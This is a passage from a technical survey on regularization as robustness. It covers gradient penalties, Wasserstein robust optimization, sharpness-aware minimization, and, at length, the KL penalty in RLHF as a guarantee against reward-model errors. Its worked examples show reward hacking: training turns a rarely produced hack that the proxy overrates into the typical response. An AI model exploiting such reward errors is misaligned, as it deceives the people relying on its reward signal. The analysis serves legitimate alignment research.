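The collapse still happens. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced it while saving frequent snapshots of the weights, and compared the collapsed network with a running average of its earlier weights, which was still robust. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so nothing in the training loss pushes the weights back. Pan resets the weights to the average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. This prevented a lasting collapse in every run that used a modified training method, but with plain one-step training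 the average eventually drifts too.

### How well the gradient penalty protects

For a long time, gradient penalties seemed much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got much closer on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They penalized the 1-norm of the input gradient on unaltered images only and then tested the network with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The percentages of correct answers were:

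| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.19 | 77.78 | 77.20 |
| 1/255 | 0 | 72.04 | 72.46 |
| 2/255 | 0 | 66.20 | 67.38 |
| 4/255 | 0 | 51.58 | 56.12 |

The gap widens as the attack grows, as expected of a first-order approximation. The adversarial training in the table used changes of 4/255, so training on smaller attacks might do better in the middle rows. Even so, the penalty achieves over 90% of adversarial training's robustness at 4/255 in about 63% of the computing time.

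That result depends on smooth activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside a network. In a smaller network with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, the gradient penalty reached only 6.82%, against 31.60% for adversarial training. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth alternative raised the penalty's result to 30.00% and adversarial training's to just 32.64%. The penalty uses the gradient, so minimizing it requires a gradient that changes smoothly. But smoother activation functions are not always better. Yu and colleagues varied the function's curvature under three kinds of adversarial training and found the best robustness at intermediate values, though they ran each setting only once.

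In August 2026, Johnson and Rim reported a similar pattern in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. They penalize the network's response along a few sensitive directions, which they compute from its weights and active units. On handwritten digits, the penalty matched 40-step adversarial training for changes of up to 1.2% of the image's 2-norm, but did worse for larger changes. They do not claim that this range holds for larger images. So as of late 2026, a penalty can stand in for an adversary who makes small changes, but how small depends on the network, and only testing with a strong attack can show whether the protection is real.

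### Moving the whole distribution

So far the adversary has had a separate limit for each input. Distributionally robust optimization instead sets one limit for the whole distribution of examples, usually on the *Wasserstein distance*, also called the earth mover's distance (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017, *Regularization via Mass Transportation*). This is the smallest average distance that the probability in one distribution has to move to turn it into another. With a limit of 0.1, the adversary may move every example by 0.1, or move one example in a hundred by 10 and leave the rest alone.

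Suppose that the loss never rises by more than *K* per unit of distance. The smallest such *K* is the loss's *Lipschitz constant*. Moving examples at a total cost of ε then adds at most ε*K* to the average loss:

$$\max_{W(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[L]+\varepsilon K ,$$

where *P* is the distribution of the training data and *W* the Wasserstein distance. The right-hand side is the ordinary loss with a penalty on its steepest slope. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, *K* is the dual norm of the weights, and the adversary can get as close to the bound as desired. Let every example have the margin of 1.5 from before, with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate and an average limit of 0.1:

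| Share of examples moved | Distance each | Increase in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.062 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.150 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.283 |
| Ever fewer | Ever further | Approaches 0.3 |

The limit of 0.3 equals the ordinary 1-norm penalty, which overestimated the damage when the change to each input was bounded separately. The penalty gives the correct worst case when an adversary can use the whole allowance on a few examples and change them beyond recognition.

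Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, prove equalities of this sort for logistic regression and support vector machines. Equality requires the labels to stay fixed; Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the classical penalties appear when examples with different labels are treated as infinitely far apart. The loss must also come arbitrarily close to its steepest slope somewhere, and inputs must be free to move far enough to get there. If pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, for example, the penalty generally gives only an upper bound.

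The squared loss in regression has no steepest slope, so an adversary with a limited average distance could raise it without bound. Blanchet and colleagues therefore charge for squared distance. If δ is the limit on that cost, the worst-case average squared residual, minimized over the coefficients, equals the minimum of

$$\Big(\sqrt{\text{average squared residual}}+\sqrt{\delta}\,\|w\|_{*}\Big)^{2}.$$

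For 100 houses with residuals of 0.5, coefficients (3, 4), the 2-norm and δ = 0.0001, the worst-case mean squared residual is 0.3025. The Frobenius limit gave the same worst case, as a squared residual norm of 30.25 summed over the 100 houses. Setting the limit on a distribution instead lets a statistician derive the penalty weight from the sample size. Blanchet and colleagues do this, and their weights perform about as well as those chosen by trial on held-out data.

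A penalty can work well even when its uncertainty set does not contain the true distribution, so these weights may not reflect beliefs about errors. According to Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, Wasserstein limits that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size are the best choice for large samples, but the resulting sets are too small to contain the true distribution reliably.

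For neural networks, bounds and approximations again replace the equality. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and Roth and colleagues point out that this slope may occur where there are no data, such as in the sharp transition between two classes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) shows that, for smooth losses, penalizing the gradient norm approximates the distributional worst case to first order. Adversarial training is the case in which each input has its own limit on how far it can move. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) proves equalities under a weaker Lipschitz condition, which limits the rise in loss only for moves that start from a chosen set of points.

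### Perturbing the weights

An adversary can also change the network's own parameters. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), which Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. It aims to minimize the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights θ, and the same first-order step as before turns this into a penalty:

$$\max_{\|u\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+u)\;\approx\;L(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|_2 .$$

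The gradient is now with respect to the parameters, and the data stay as they are. At each step, the algorithm moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) places this in a larger family. For a penalty of λ times the gradient norm, the update direction is approximately

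$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\rho}\Big)\nabla L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{\rho}\,\nabla L\!\Big(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}\Big),$$

and SAM is the case λ = ρ, where the first term disappears. The formula works because the gradient of a gradient norm depends on the curvature of the loss, which one can estimate by comparing the gradients at two nearby points.

This approximation is worst at the bottom of a valley. The losses 5θ² and 0.5θ² both have zero gradient at θ = 0, so the penalty is zero for both. But the highest loss within ρ = 0.1 of that point is 0.05 in the sharp valley and 0.005 in the flat one. The first-order penalty misses this difference, which the method is supposed to detect. In practice, each update uses a small random batch of data, on which the gradient, and therefore the penalty, is rarely zero.

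Robustness to changes in the weights does not guarantee robustness to changes in the inputs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that the two often occur together in experiments, but that there is not yet a theory of how controlling the parameter gradient also controls the input gradient. Researchers have nevertheless tried gradient penalties against reward hacking, where the error is in the reward rather than in the inputs or weights.

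The adversary has now changed four things, none of them the reward:

- *The data matrix in regression.* The penalty is a norm of the coefficients and can be exact.
- *Each input separately.* The penalty is a norm of the input gradient and holds to first order.
- *The distribution of examples.* The penalty is a norm of the weights, exact for some linear models, or a Lipschitz constant, which in general gives an upper bound.
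- *The weights of the network.* The penalty is the norm of the parameter gradient and holds to first order.

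## What reward errors does a KL penalty guard against?

With the KL penalty, the adversary changes the reward itself, and the penalty again equals a worst case exactly. Take a single prompt, and let the adversary subtract an amount Δ(*y*) from the reward of each response *y*. Since the true reward is the proxy reward minus the reward error, Δ is a possible reward error. The adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies

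$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\;\le\;1 .$$

The average of e^(Δ/β) under the reference policy must be at most one. For every policy, the worst error that meets this condition lowers the average reward by exactly β times the KL divergence. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the set of allowed errors in this form. The paper writes the penalty weight as 1/β, so its β = 10 is β = 0.1 here.

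### The convex conjugate

Suppose that the proxy overrates each response by Δ(*y*). The true reward of a policy π is then lower than its proxy reward by the average of Δ under π. Training has already charged the policy a penalty *f*(π), and if the penalty is at least as large as the loss, the penalized score does not overstate the true reward. The *convex conjugate* of the penalty is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed it:

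$$f^{*}(\Delta)=\max_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_y \pi(y)\,\Delta(y)-f(\pi)\Big\}.$$

If *f*\*(Δ) is zero or less, the penalty covers the error Δ for every policy.

If the penalty is convex (its graph curves upward, like a bowl), the conjugate contains the same information as the penalty. A convex curve is fully described by its tangent lines, and the tangent with slope Δ crosses the vertical axis at −*f*\*(Δ). Taking the conjugate again therefore gives back the penalty, written as a maximum over Δ, which the adversary chooses.

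For the KL penalty, one line of algebra gives the conjugate:

$$\sum_y \pi\,\Delta-\beta\sum_y \pi\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}
=\beta\sum_y \pi\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{\pi}
\;\le\;\beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

The inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. The two sides are equal when the fraction inside the logarithm is the same for every response, that is, when π is proportional to π_ref e^(Δ/β). The conjugate is therefore the right-hand side, which is zero or less exactly when the exponential average is at most one. The errors that meet this condition form the largest set that the penalty covers for every policy, because any other error exceeds the penalty for some policy.

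The adversary can also use up the whole penalty, whatever the policy. The error that does so is

$$\Delta_{\pi}(y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

It stays within the limit, because π_ref times e^(Δ/β) is then just π, and the probabilities in π add up to one. Its average under π is β times the KL divergence, by definition. Together, the two halves of the argument give

$$\min_{\Delta\ \text{allowed}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r-\Delta\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) .$$

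Since this holds for every policy, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is also the one with the best worst case.

### An example with two responses

The same algebra, with the proxy reward in place of Δ, shows which policy maximizes the penalized reward. It multiplies each reference probability by e^(*r̂*/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If we subtract the worst error for this policy from the proxy reward, every response ends up with the same reward:

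$$\hat r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\beta\log\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{\hat r(y')/\beta}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *y*. Game theorists call this *indifference*: once the adversary has moved, no response is better than another.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the set with two actions whose rewards are 1.1 and 0.8, and a reference policy that chooses each half the time. With β = 1, the first response gains a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35, over the second, so the best policy is (0.574, 0.426). The worst errors are log(0.574/0.5) = 0.139 and log(0.426/0.5) = −0.161. Subtracting them gives 1.1 − 0.139 = 0.961 and 0.8 + 0.161 = 0.961. The penalized score is also 0.961, since the average reward is 0.972 and the penalty 0.011. Other weights give:

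| | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.507, 0.493 | 0.574, 0.426 | 0.953, 0.047 |
| Worst errors | 0.149, −0.151 | 0.139, −0.161 | 0.064, −0.236 |
| Both rewards after the worst errors | 0.951 | 0.961 | 1.036 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.952 | 0.972 | 1.086 |
| Penalty paid | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.050 |
| Upper limit on either deduction | 6.93 | 0.693 | 0.069 |

The smallest penalty weight produces the largest penalty here because the policy moves so much further. The last row, which comes from the budget, is a better guide to the protection. No single term in the budget may exceed one, so the deduction from a response with reference probability ½ cannot exceed β log 2.

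Indifference holds only for the best policy. If β = 1 and the policy stays at an even split, the worst-case error is zero for both responses, so their rewards remain 1.1 and 0.8. The worst-case average is 0.95, slightly below the best policy's 0.961.

In the worst case for the best policy, all responses have the same true reward, so every difference in the proxy reward is error and training has achieved nothing. This holds for any β, which affects only the level of that shared true reward.

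### The threat model in words

A KL penalty guards against a proxy that overrates the responses training has made more likely and underrates those it has made less likely. The adversary lowers the reward most for the responses whose probability has grown by the largest factor.

A budget limits these errors separately for each prompt. Each error uses up an amount e^(Δ/β), weighted by how often the reference policy gives the response. At β = 0.1, one more point of error multiplies this amount by about 22,000. Large errors therefore fit into the budget only on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, and no response can be overrated by more than

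$$\beta\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

For β = 0.1, this limit is 0.07 points for a response that the reference policy gives half the time, 0.46 for one it gives 1% of the time and 1.38 for one it gives one time in a million. So the penalty assumes that the proxy is accurate on common responses and may be less accurate on rare ones. But the limit grows slowly, by only 0.69 points when a response is a thousand times rarer.

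The budget also requires the proxy to underrate some responses if it overrates others, because the exponential average already reaches its limit of one when every error is zero. In the example with β = 1, an adversary who lowers the first reward by 0.3 must raise the second by at least 0.43. If the overrated response is rare, the proxy only needs to underrate the others slightly. At β = 0.1, it may overrate a one-in-a-million response by 1.3 points if it underrates all the others by 0.06.

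The penalty weight changes both the size and the shape of the set. Brekelmans and colleagues plot the set for their two-action example and find that its boundary is nearly a straight line when the penalty is strong. The budget then amounts to a limit on the plain average of the errors under the reference policy. The adversary can move reward from one response to another almost freely, so the only safe choice is to stay close to the reference policy. When the penalty is weak, the set is nearly rectangular. The adversary can take away hardly any reward, and the best policy relies almost entirely on the proxy.

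### Several steps

When an agent makes a series of decisions, the budget applies in each state, and the formula for the worst error stays the same. For the best policy, this error also equals the *advantage* of an action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it minus the value of the state it was taken in. The adversary can therefore reduce immediate reward to cancel a later benefit.

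Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it earns 5 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 for stepping into water. They used a uniform reference policy and three penalty strengths, and computed the worst reward error for each move in each square. With the two stronger penalties, the worst errors next to the goal lower the reward for moving toward it and raise the reward for moving up or down toward the water. With the strongest penalty, the agent prepares for large errors but has a lower penalized score. With the weakest, it behaves almost as if there were no penalty. The researchers also checked indifference in every square, which confirmed that training had found the best policies.

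The demonstration illustrates the theorem using errors computed from the formula. It doesn't test the agents on rewards that people had misspecified, so it gives no evidence about how common such errors are.

For a language model, the action can be the whole response, as above, or a single token, with the text so far as the state. An adversary who stays within the budget at every token also stays within it for the whole response, because the exponential of the summed errors is a product with one factor per token, and each factor averages at most one whatever text came before.

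### How the result developed

The first version, in Ortega and Lee's *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), concerned a single decision. They were studying agents that lack the resources to evaluate every option. In their theory, the KL term represents the resources used to process information, and errors aren't mentioned. They took the conjugate and found an imaginary adversary, who can reduce the agent's reward by any amount but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. They also proved that the adversary's best choice leaves the agent indifferent between its options, and concluded that an agent protects itself by randomizing. Their formula for the reductions contains an extra constant because they scale the adversary's penalty differently. At β = 0.1, this makes every reduction 0.23 lower than here, which doesn't affect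 comparisons between responses.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) extends the analysis to several steps for an entropy bonus, a reward for acting randomly. The limit on the adversary's changes to the reward applies on average over the states the agent visits, so the changes can be large in a few of them. The paper also covers changes in how the environment responds to actions. In one test, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and Eysenbach and Levine added an obstacle after training. The policy trained with the bonus often got around the obstacle, while the ordinary policy almost always hit it. The theorem for such changes is weaker, because it gives only a lower bound on the worst case and requires training with a modified, more pessimistic reward.

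Eysenbach and Levine also reported that training with an entropy bonus is "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on", which would be odd for a method meant to tolerate errors around that reward. Brekelmans and colleagues trace the problem to a constant, the difference between an entropy bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. When the budget includes the reference policy, the set of rewards includes the original one, and a stronger penalty gives more protection, as one would expect.

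Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a version of this result for any convex penalty on how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there. They also showed that the policy found with the penalty is optimal for the worst-case reward when there is no penalty. They call this "particularly striking", but it is less informative than it sounds. In the two-response example, the worst-case reward is 0.961 for both responses, so every policy is optimal for it. The worst-case reward they derive for several steps also makes every policy optimal, since every policy earns the same expected total from a given starting state.

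One can also start with the errors and derive the penalty from them. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) chooses an uncertainty set and derives the penalty as the largest loss that an error in the set can cause. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a multi-step decision problem.) If the set limits the 2-norm of the reward errors in a state to α, the penalty is α times the 2-norm of the policy's probabilities there, much as in regression. If the environment's responses are uncertain too, the penalty must also depend on the agent's estimates of future reward, so a penalty on the policy alone covers only errors in the reward.

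Using the equivalent penalty can be much faster than computing the worst case directly. On a grid of 25 squares, Derman and colleagues computed the worst-case value of one policy in 54.8 seconds by direct optimization and in 0.02 seconds with the penalty.

For the KL penalty, Derman and colleagues give a set that limits the deduction for each response separately, to at most β times the log ratio of its trained to its reference probability. This produces the right penalty, but the limits change whenever the policy changes, so they can't be specified before training. Fixed separate limits would give the policy no reason to hedge, as with the separate deductions considered earlier. Brekelmans and colleagues' set can be specified before training because it depends only on β and the reference policy. It contains the set that Derman and colleagues would assign to any policy. Brekelmans and colleagues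 also cover a family of other divergences, which assume different budgets.

Few works connect robustness with regularization in reinforcement learning. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) lists only four, and Ortega and Lee's is not among them.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If the reward error *e* lies in the set, then for any policy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^{*}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) .$$

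The guarantee doesn't require the policy to be optimal, so it applies at every stage of training. Engineers can estimate the right-hand side from the model's responses, but they need to know the true reward to check the condition.

Training can also make the model worse even when the guarantee holds. In the two-response example with β = 1, suppose that the true rewards are 0.8 and 1.3, so the errors are 0.3 and −0.5. Their exponential average is 0.98, which is within the budget. Training raises the average proxy reward from 0.95 to 0.972 but lowers the average true reward from 1.05 to 1.013. This is reward hacking as defined earlier, even though the penalty covers the error and the average true reward stays above the guaranteed 0.961. It happens because the proxy ranks the two responses in the wrong order, and a stronger penalty would reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

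For errors outside the set, a weaker guarantee may remain. Adding the same amount to every reward has no effect on training, so we can subtract a constant from the error to bring it within the budget. The smallest constant that works is

$$c=\beta\,\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{e(y)/\beta},$$

and the guaranteed true reward falls by *c*. Suppose that the reference policy gives a certain hack once in 10,000 responses. The proxy gives the hack one point more than any other response, although it is worth no more than they are, and it rates all the others correctly and equally. The constant and the effect of training are then:

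| β | Reduction in the guarantee | Share of hacks under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.116 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0.908 | Almost 100% |

Halving the KL weight β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a rare hack into the usual response. The change is sudden because of the exponential in the budget, which multiplies the hack's reference probability by about 150 at β = 0.2 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1, before rescaling.

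The constant is finite when there are finitely many responses and each error is finite. If responses can be arbitrarily long, the exponential average may be infinite, as it is for a heavy-tailed error. Then no constant brings the error within the budget, and the theorem gives no guarantee about the true reward.

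## Is that the only assumption the penalty could stand for?

Nearly every convex penalty equals the worst case over some set of reward errors, because the conjugate that produced the KL penalty's set works for any convex function of the policy that meets a mild continuity condition. Suppose an engineer dislikes semicolons and subtracts β times the probability that a response contains one. For every policy, this penalty equals the worst case over errors in which the proxy overrates responses with semicolons by up to β and overrates nothing else. This result is as sound as the one for the KL penalty, but it gives no reason to think that reward models overrate semicolons.

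A penalty can also stand for an optimistic assumption about errors. *Optimistic Robust Optimization with Applications to Machine Learning* (2017) interprets several popular non-convex penalties, which statisticians use to set coefficients to zero, as ways of planning for the best case in a set of errors.

### Which robust problem do we want to solve?

The objection came up in the comments on Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), which proposes limiting how hard an AI system optimizes according to how reliable its goal is. The proposal starts with a learned distribution over possible utility functions and a bound on its average error in predicting the true utility of ordinary policies. The bound weakens as the system departs from ordinary behavior. If no policy becomes more than ten times as probable as it was under ordinary behavior, the average error (which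 can't be negative) can grow at most tenfold. The system then picks the mix of policies with the best worst-case utility across all utility functions that satisfy the weakened bound.

A commenter replied that almost any reasonable regularizer, including the KL penalty, is optimal for some robust optimization problem. On this view, limiting optimization is a common idea, and what matters is which regularizer best captures "the robust optimization problems we want solved in practice". The commenter added that giving optimization a Bayesian form is just as trivial.

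Gillen agreed, but asked where the KL example came from. It follows from the conjugate, except that for a single decision, the commenter's budget lets the logarithm of the exponential average reach some ε above zero. The adversary can therefore subtract a further ε from every response's reward. This lowers every policy's score equally, so the best policy is the same for any ε, and the commenter's example has infinitely many uncertainty sets.

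Gillen's defense was that the post had identified the robust problem worth solving, which is to get high average utility without selecting for upward errors in the proxy. The bound also has an intuitive meaning, and nobody has to guess its value. This is the right kind of answer, because engineers can estimate such a bound from held-out data before they choose a regularizer. But the post doesn't carry it out. For the toy examples, Gillen made up a bound more than ten times the actual loss, and acknowledges that such bounds reveal little about situations that never occur in the training data. (Most of what Gillen wrote before mid-2023 no longer represents Gillen's views on how difficult alignment is, though that doesn't affect the mathematics.)

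### Entropy and KL: one policy, two sets of errors

The additive constant looks harmless, but it has misled researchers who studied the entropy bonus. If there are *n* possible responses, the entropy *H* of a policy is log *n* minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy, which gives every response the same probability. So

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]+\beta H(\pi)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})+\beta\log n .$$

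The last term is the same for every policy, so the bonus and the penalty have the same best policy. Their budgets for the adversary differ:

$$\sum_y e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\le 1\quad\text{(entropy)},\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_y e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\le 1\quad\text{(KL)}.$$

With two responses, the sets treat simple errors very differently. A positive error again means that the proxy overrates the response.

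| Errors on the two responses | Entropy set contains them for | KL set contains them for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | No β | Every β |
| 0.05 and −0.1 | No β | β of at least 0.104 |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | β of at most 0.72 | Every β |

Each set contains the errors for which the true average reward is at least the training score. Adding β log *n* raises the score, so fewer true rewards can reach it. In the earlier example with proxy rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and β = 1, the best policy scores 0.961 with the KL penalty and 1.654 with the entropy bonus. The second score is higher than either proxy reward, so the true average reward can reach it only if the proxy underrates the responses.

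A larger β raises the entropy score further and shrinks the set. Eysenbach and Levine plotted this set for several values of β, and each set lies strictly inside the sets for smaller β. They concluded that more weight on entropy makes a policy less robust, a result they called somewhat surprising. They also cautioned that robustness to more reward functions is not always desirable.

Brekelmans and colleagues redrew the plot and shifted each curve by β log 2, the constant for two actions. The order reversed, and a stronger penalty now had a larger set. The reason is a standard inequality. Raising both sides of the KL budget to the power β gives

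$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_y \big(e^{\Delta(y)}\big)^{1/\beta}\Big)^{\beta}\le 1 ,$$

where the left-hand side is a *power mean* of the numbers e^Δ with exponent 1/β. Power means never rise when the exponent falls, so any error that fits the budget still fits it at a larger β. If a sum replaces the average, the inequality runs the other way.

The correction is sensible, since a threat model should allow for the proxy being right. It also keeps the best policy's score between the reference policy's average reward and the highest reward, as one would expect of a cautious estimate. But the correction is a convention that training doesn't require. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, the constant is 11.5β per token. At β = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum for a 100-token response differs by 115 points between the two conventions, even though the trained model is the same.

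Even with the constant fixed, the set can have more than one shape. Derman and colleagues assign separate limits to the KL penalty, and these give the same worst case for the policy in question. In the two-response example with β = 1, the proxy must underrate the second response by at least 0.161 under their limits, so their set also excludes a correct proxy.

### A Bayesian update, with no adversary

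Another reading of the KL penalty does without errors altogether. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to one. The best policy under a KL penalty has exactly this form:

$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, therefore treats the reference policy as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood. The exponential must not exceed one to be a valid probability, so the paper assumes that all rewards are zero or negative. If the rewards have an upper limit, subtracting a constant can ensure this. In the paper's example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best policy then produces the texts that the reference model would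 produce, conditional on their being inoffensive.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and they have a 90% and a 30% chance of being inoffensive. The update gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Halving β squares the likelihoods, as if two independent checks had both passed, and the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. In this reading, a larger β means that a reward provides less evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also describes the update in these terms, noting that a strong penalty makes it modest.

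The KL objective also equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained policy and π\*, so training moves the model toward the Bayesian answer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which simulates reinforcement learning for black-box agents, repeats the proof and notes that it is mathematically the standard justification of variational inference, a method for approximating Bayesian updates. In practice, this means sampling methods can target the same distribution without training the model, for example by drawing responses from the reference model and discarding the unacceptable ones.

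Both readings predict the same behavior, including the same hacks. The reference policy gives the earlier hack once in 10,000 responses, so the prior odds are about 1 to 10,000. At β = 0.1, the likelihood favors the hack by about 22,000 to one, which raises the odds to about 2.2 to one, or the same 69%.

But the readings give different reasons for using the penalty. Korbak and colleagues start from *distribution collapse*, where the best policy without a penalty produces only the highest-scoring response. They argue that this problem is separate from reward misspecification, because we would not want a model that always produces the same text even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If the penalty only guarded against reward errors, a perfect reward would make it pointless. In their account, it expresses a preference for variety and fluency, which no score for individual responses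 can fully represent.

The Bayesian reading also has gaps. It takes the reward at face value as evidence, and Korbak and colleagues distinguish a wrong description of the task from a failure to approximate the update. They concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. The likelihood also doesn't have to be exponential. For a strict rule, such as never swearing, they would set it to zero for violations and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

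Textbook ridge regression can be interpreted in the same two ways. If the errors in the prices are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the analyst's prior for each coefficient is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the most probable coefficients are the ridge solution with weight μ = σ²/τ². In the earlier example of 100 houses, random measurement errors of up to 0.03 led to μ = 0.03. With σ = 0.5, a prior with τ of about 2.9 and no measurement errors gives the same weight. Both assumptions produce the same fitted model, although one is about the measurements and the other is about the coefficients.

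### When the reference model is the unreliable part

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) connect β to noisy training data. They study *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats β log[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)], plus a constant for each prompt, as the reward of a response *y*, and adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict which responses people preferred.

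If low-quality texts have shaped the reference model, a good policy may lie far from it. Wu and colleagues therefore allow a larger divergence η when the reference model is noisier, and relate this to the penalty weight by

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the reward under }\pi_{\text{ref}}}{2\eta}} .$$

More noise then calls for a smaller β, whereas distrust of the reward calls for a larger one. (The formula is exact for normally distributed rewards but otherwise only approximate. In the two-response example, it gives 1.01 when β is 1, but 0.15 when β is 0.1.)

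Their experiments support the advice. On film reviews, they trained the reference model on poor text from an unrefined model, and β = 0.01 then worked better than 0.1. On a set of dialogues, the best β fell as they added more rejected responses to the reference model's training data. An engineer who distrusts both the reward and the reference model gets conflicting advice that no single penalty weight can satisfy.

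The objective that Wu and colleagues present as distributionally robust optimization has no adversary. Optimizing the policy selects a distribution within the permitted distance that increases reward. The experiments show that a policy should be held less closely to a poor reference model, which is a reasonable finding but not a worst-case guarantee.

β also doesn't protect DPO against swapped preference labels, which mark the worse response as the better one. Such labels distort the implied rewards directly. When Wu and colleagues swapped 40% of the labels, performance dropped sharply, and lowering β didn't restore it. Their remedy adds a second parameter, β′, and weights each comparison by p^(1/β′), where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. If two comparisons have p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, ordinary DPO counts them equally. With β′ = 1, the second gets 10% of the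 total weight, and with β′ = 0.5 it gets about 1%.

This remedy favors the comparisons that the model already fits, which makes it a best-case method, although they describe it, too, as preparing for the worst case. *Optimistic Robust Optimization with Applications to Machine Learning* finds the same structure in successful ways of handling outliers. A worst-case method would put the most weight on the comparisons that the model fits worst, many of which would be mislabeled. Caution about errors therefore doesn't always mean pessimism, and Bayesian and adversarial treatments of an uncertain reward can even adjust the reward in opposite directions.

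### What the robust reading still establishes

The contents of the set can be informative, even though the existence of a worst case proves little. An engineer can check whether a reward model overrates semicolons, and can likewise compare the KL penalty's set with measured reward errors. If the errors lie in the set, the guarantee holds, whatever the engineer's reason for adding the penalty.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose two equally common responses have true rewards of 3 and 0, and the proxy gives them 5 and 0. At β = 1, the two-point error is outside the budget. Training still raises the average true reward from 1.5 to 2.98, because the overrated response is also the better one. An error outside the set means only that the penalty may be too small for some policy. Showing that training will produce that policy requires further evidence.

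The choice of constant has less effect on which errors the penalty cannot cover. Moving from the entropy convention to the KL convention, or changing the commenter's ε, shifts the guarantee by a finite amount, so every version of the set excludes heavy-tailed errors.

We can't infer designers' beliefs from the objective alone, since they can use the same one because they distrust the reward, want to perform a Bayesian update or want varied text. An engineer who sets β = 0.1 to keep the text fluent gets the same protection and the same exposure to hacks as one who sets it out of distrust for the reward model.

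## Do real reward models err in the way the KL penalty assumes?

Real reward models err only partly in the way the KL penalty assumes. The penalty gives no guarantee, at any weight, against an error whose large values are too common. The few reward models that researchers have tested don't appear to make such errors on ordinary text. Training still exploits these models, probably because their largest errors tend to fall on poor responses. The penalty also assumes that staying near the reference policy is safe, but a reference policy that imitates people can give responses that no person would.

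### Errors that no penalty weight covers

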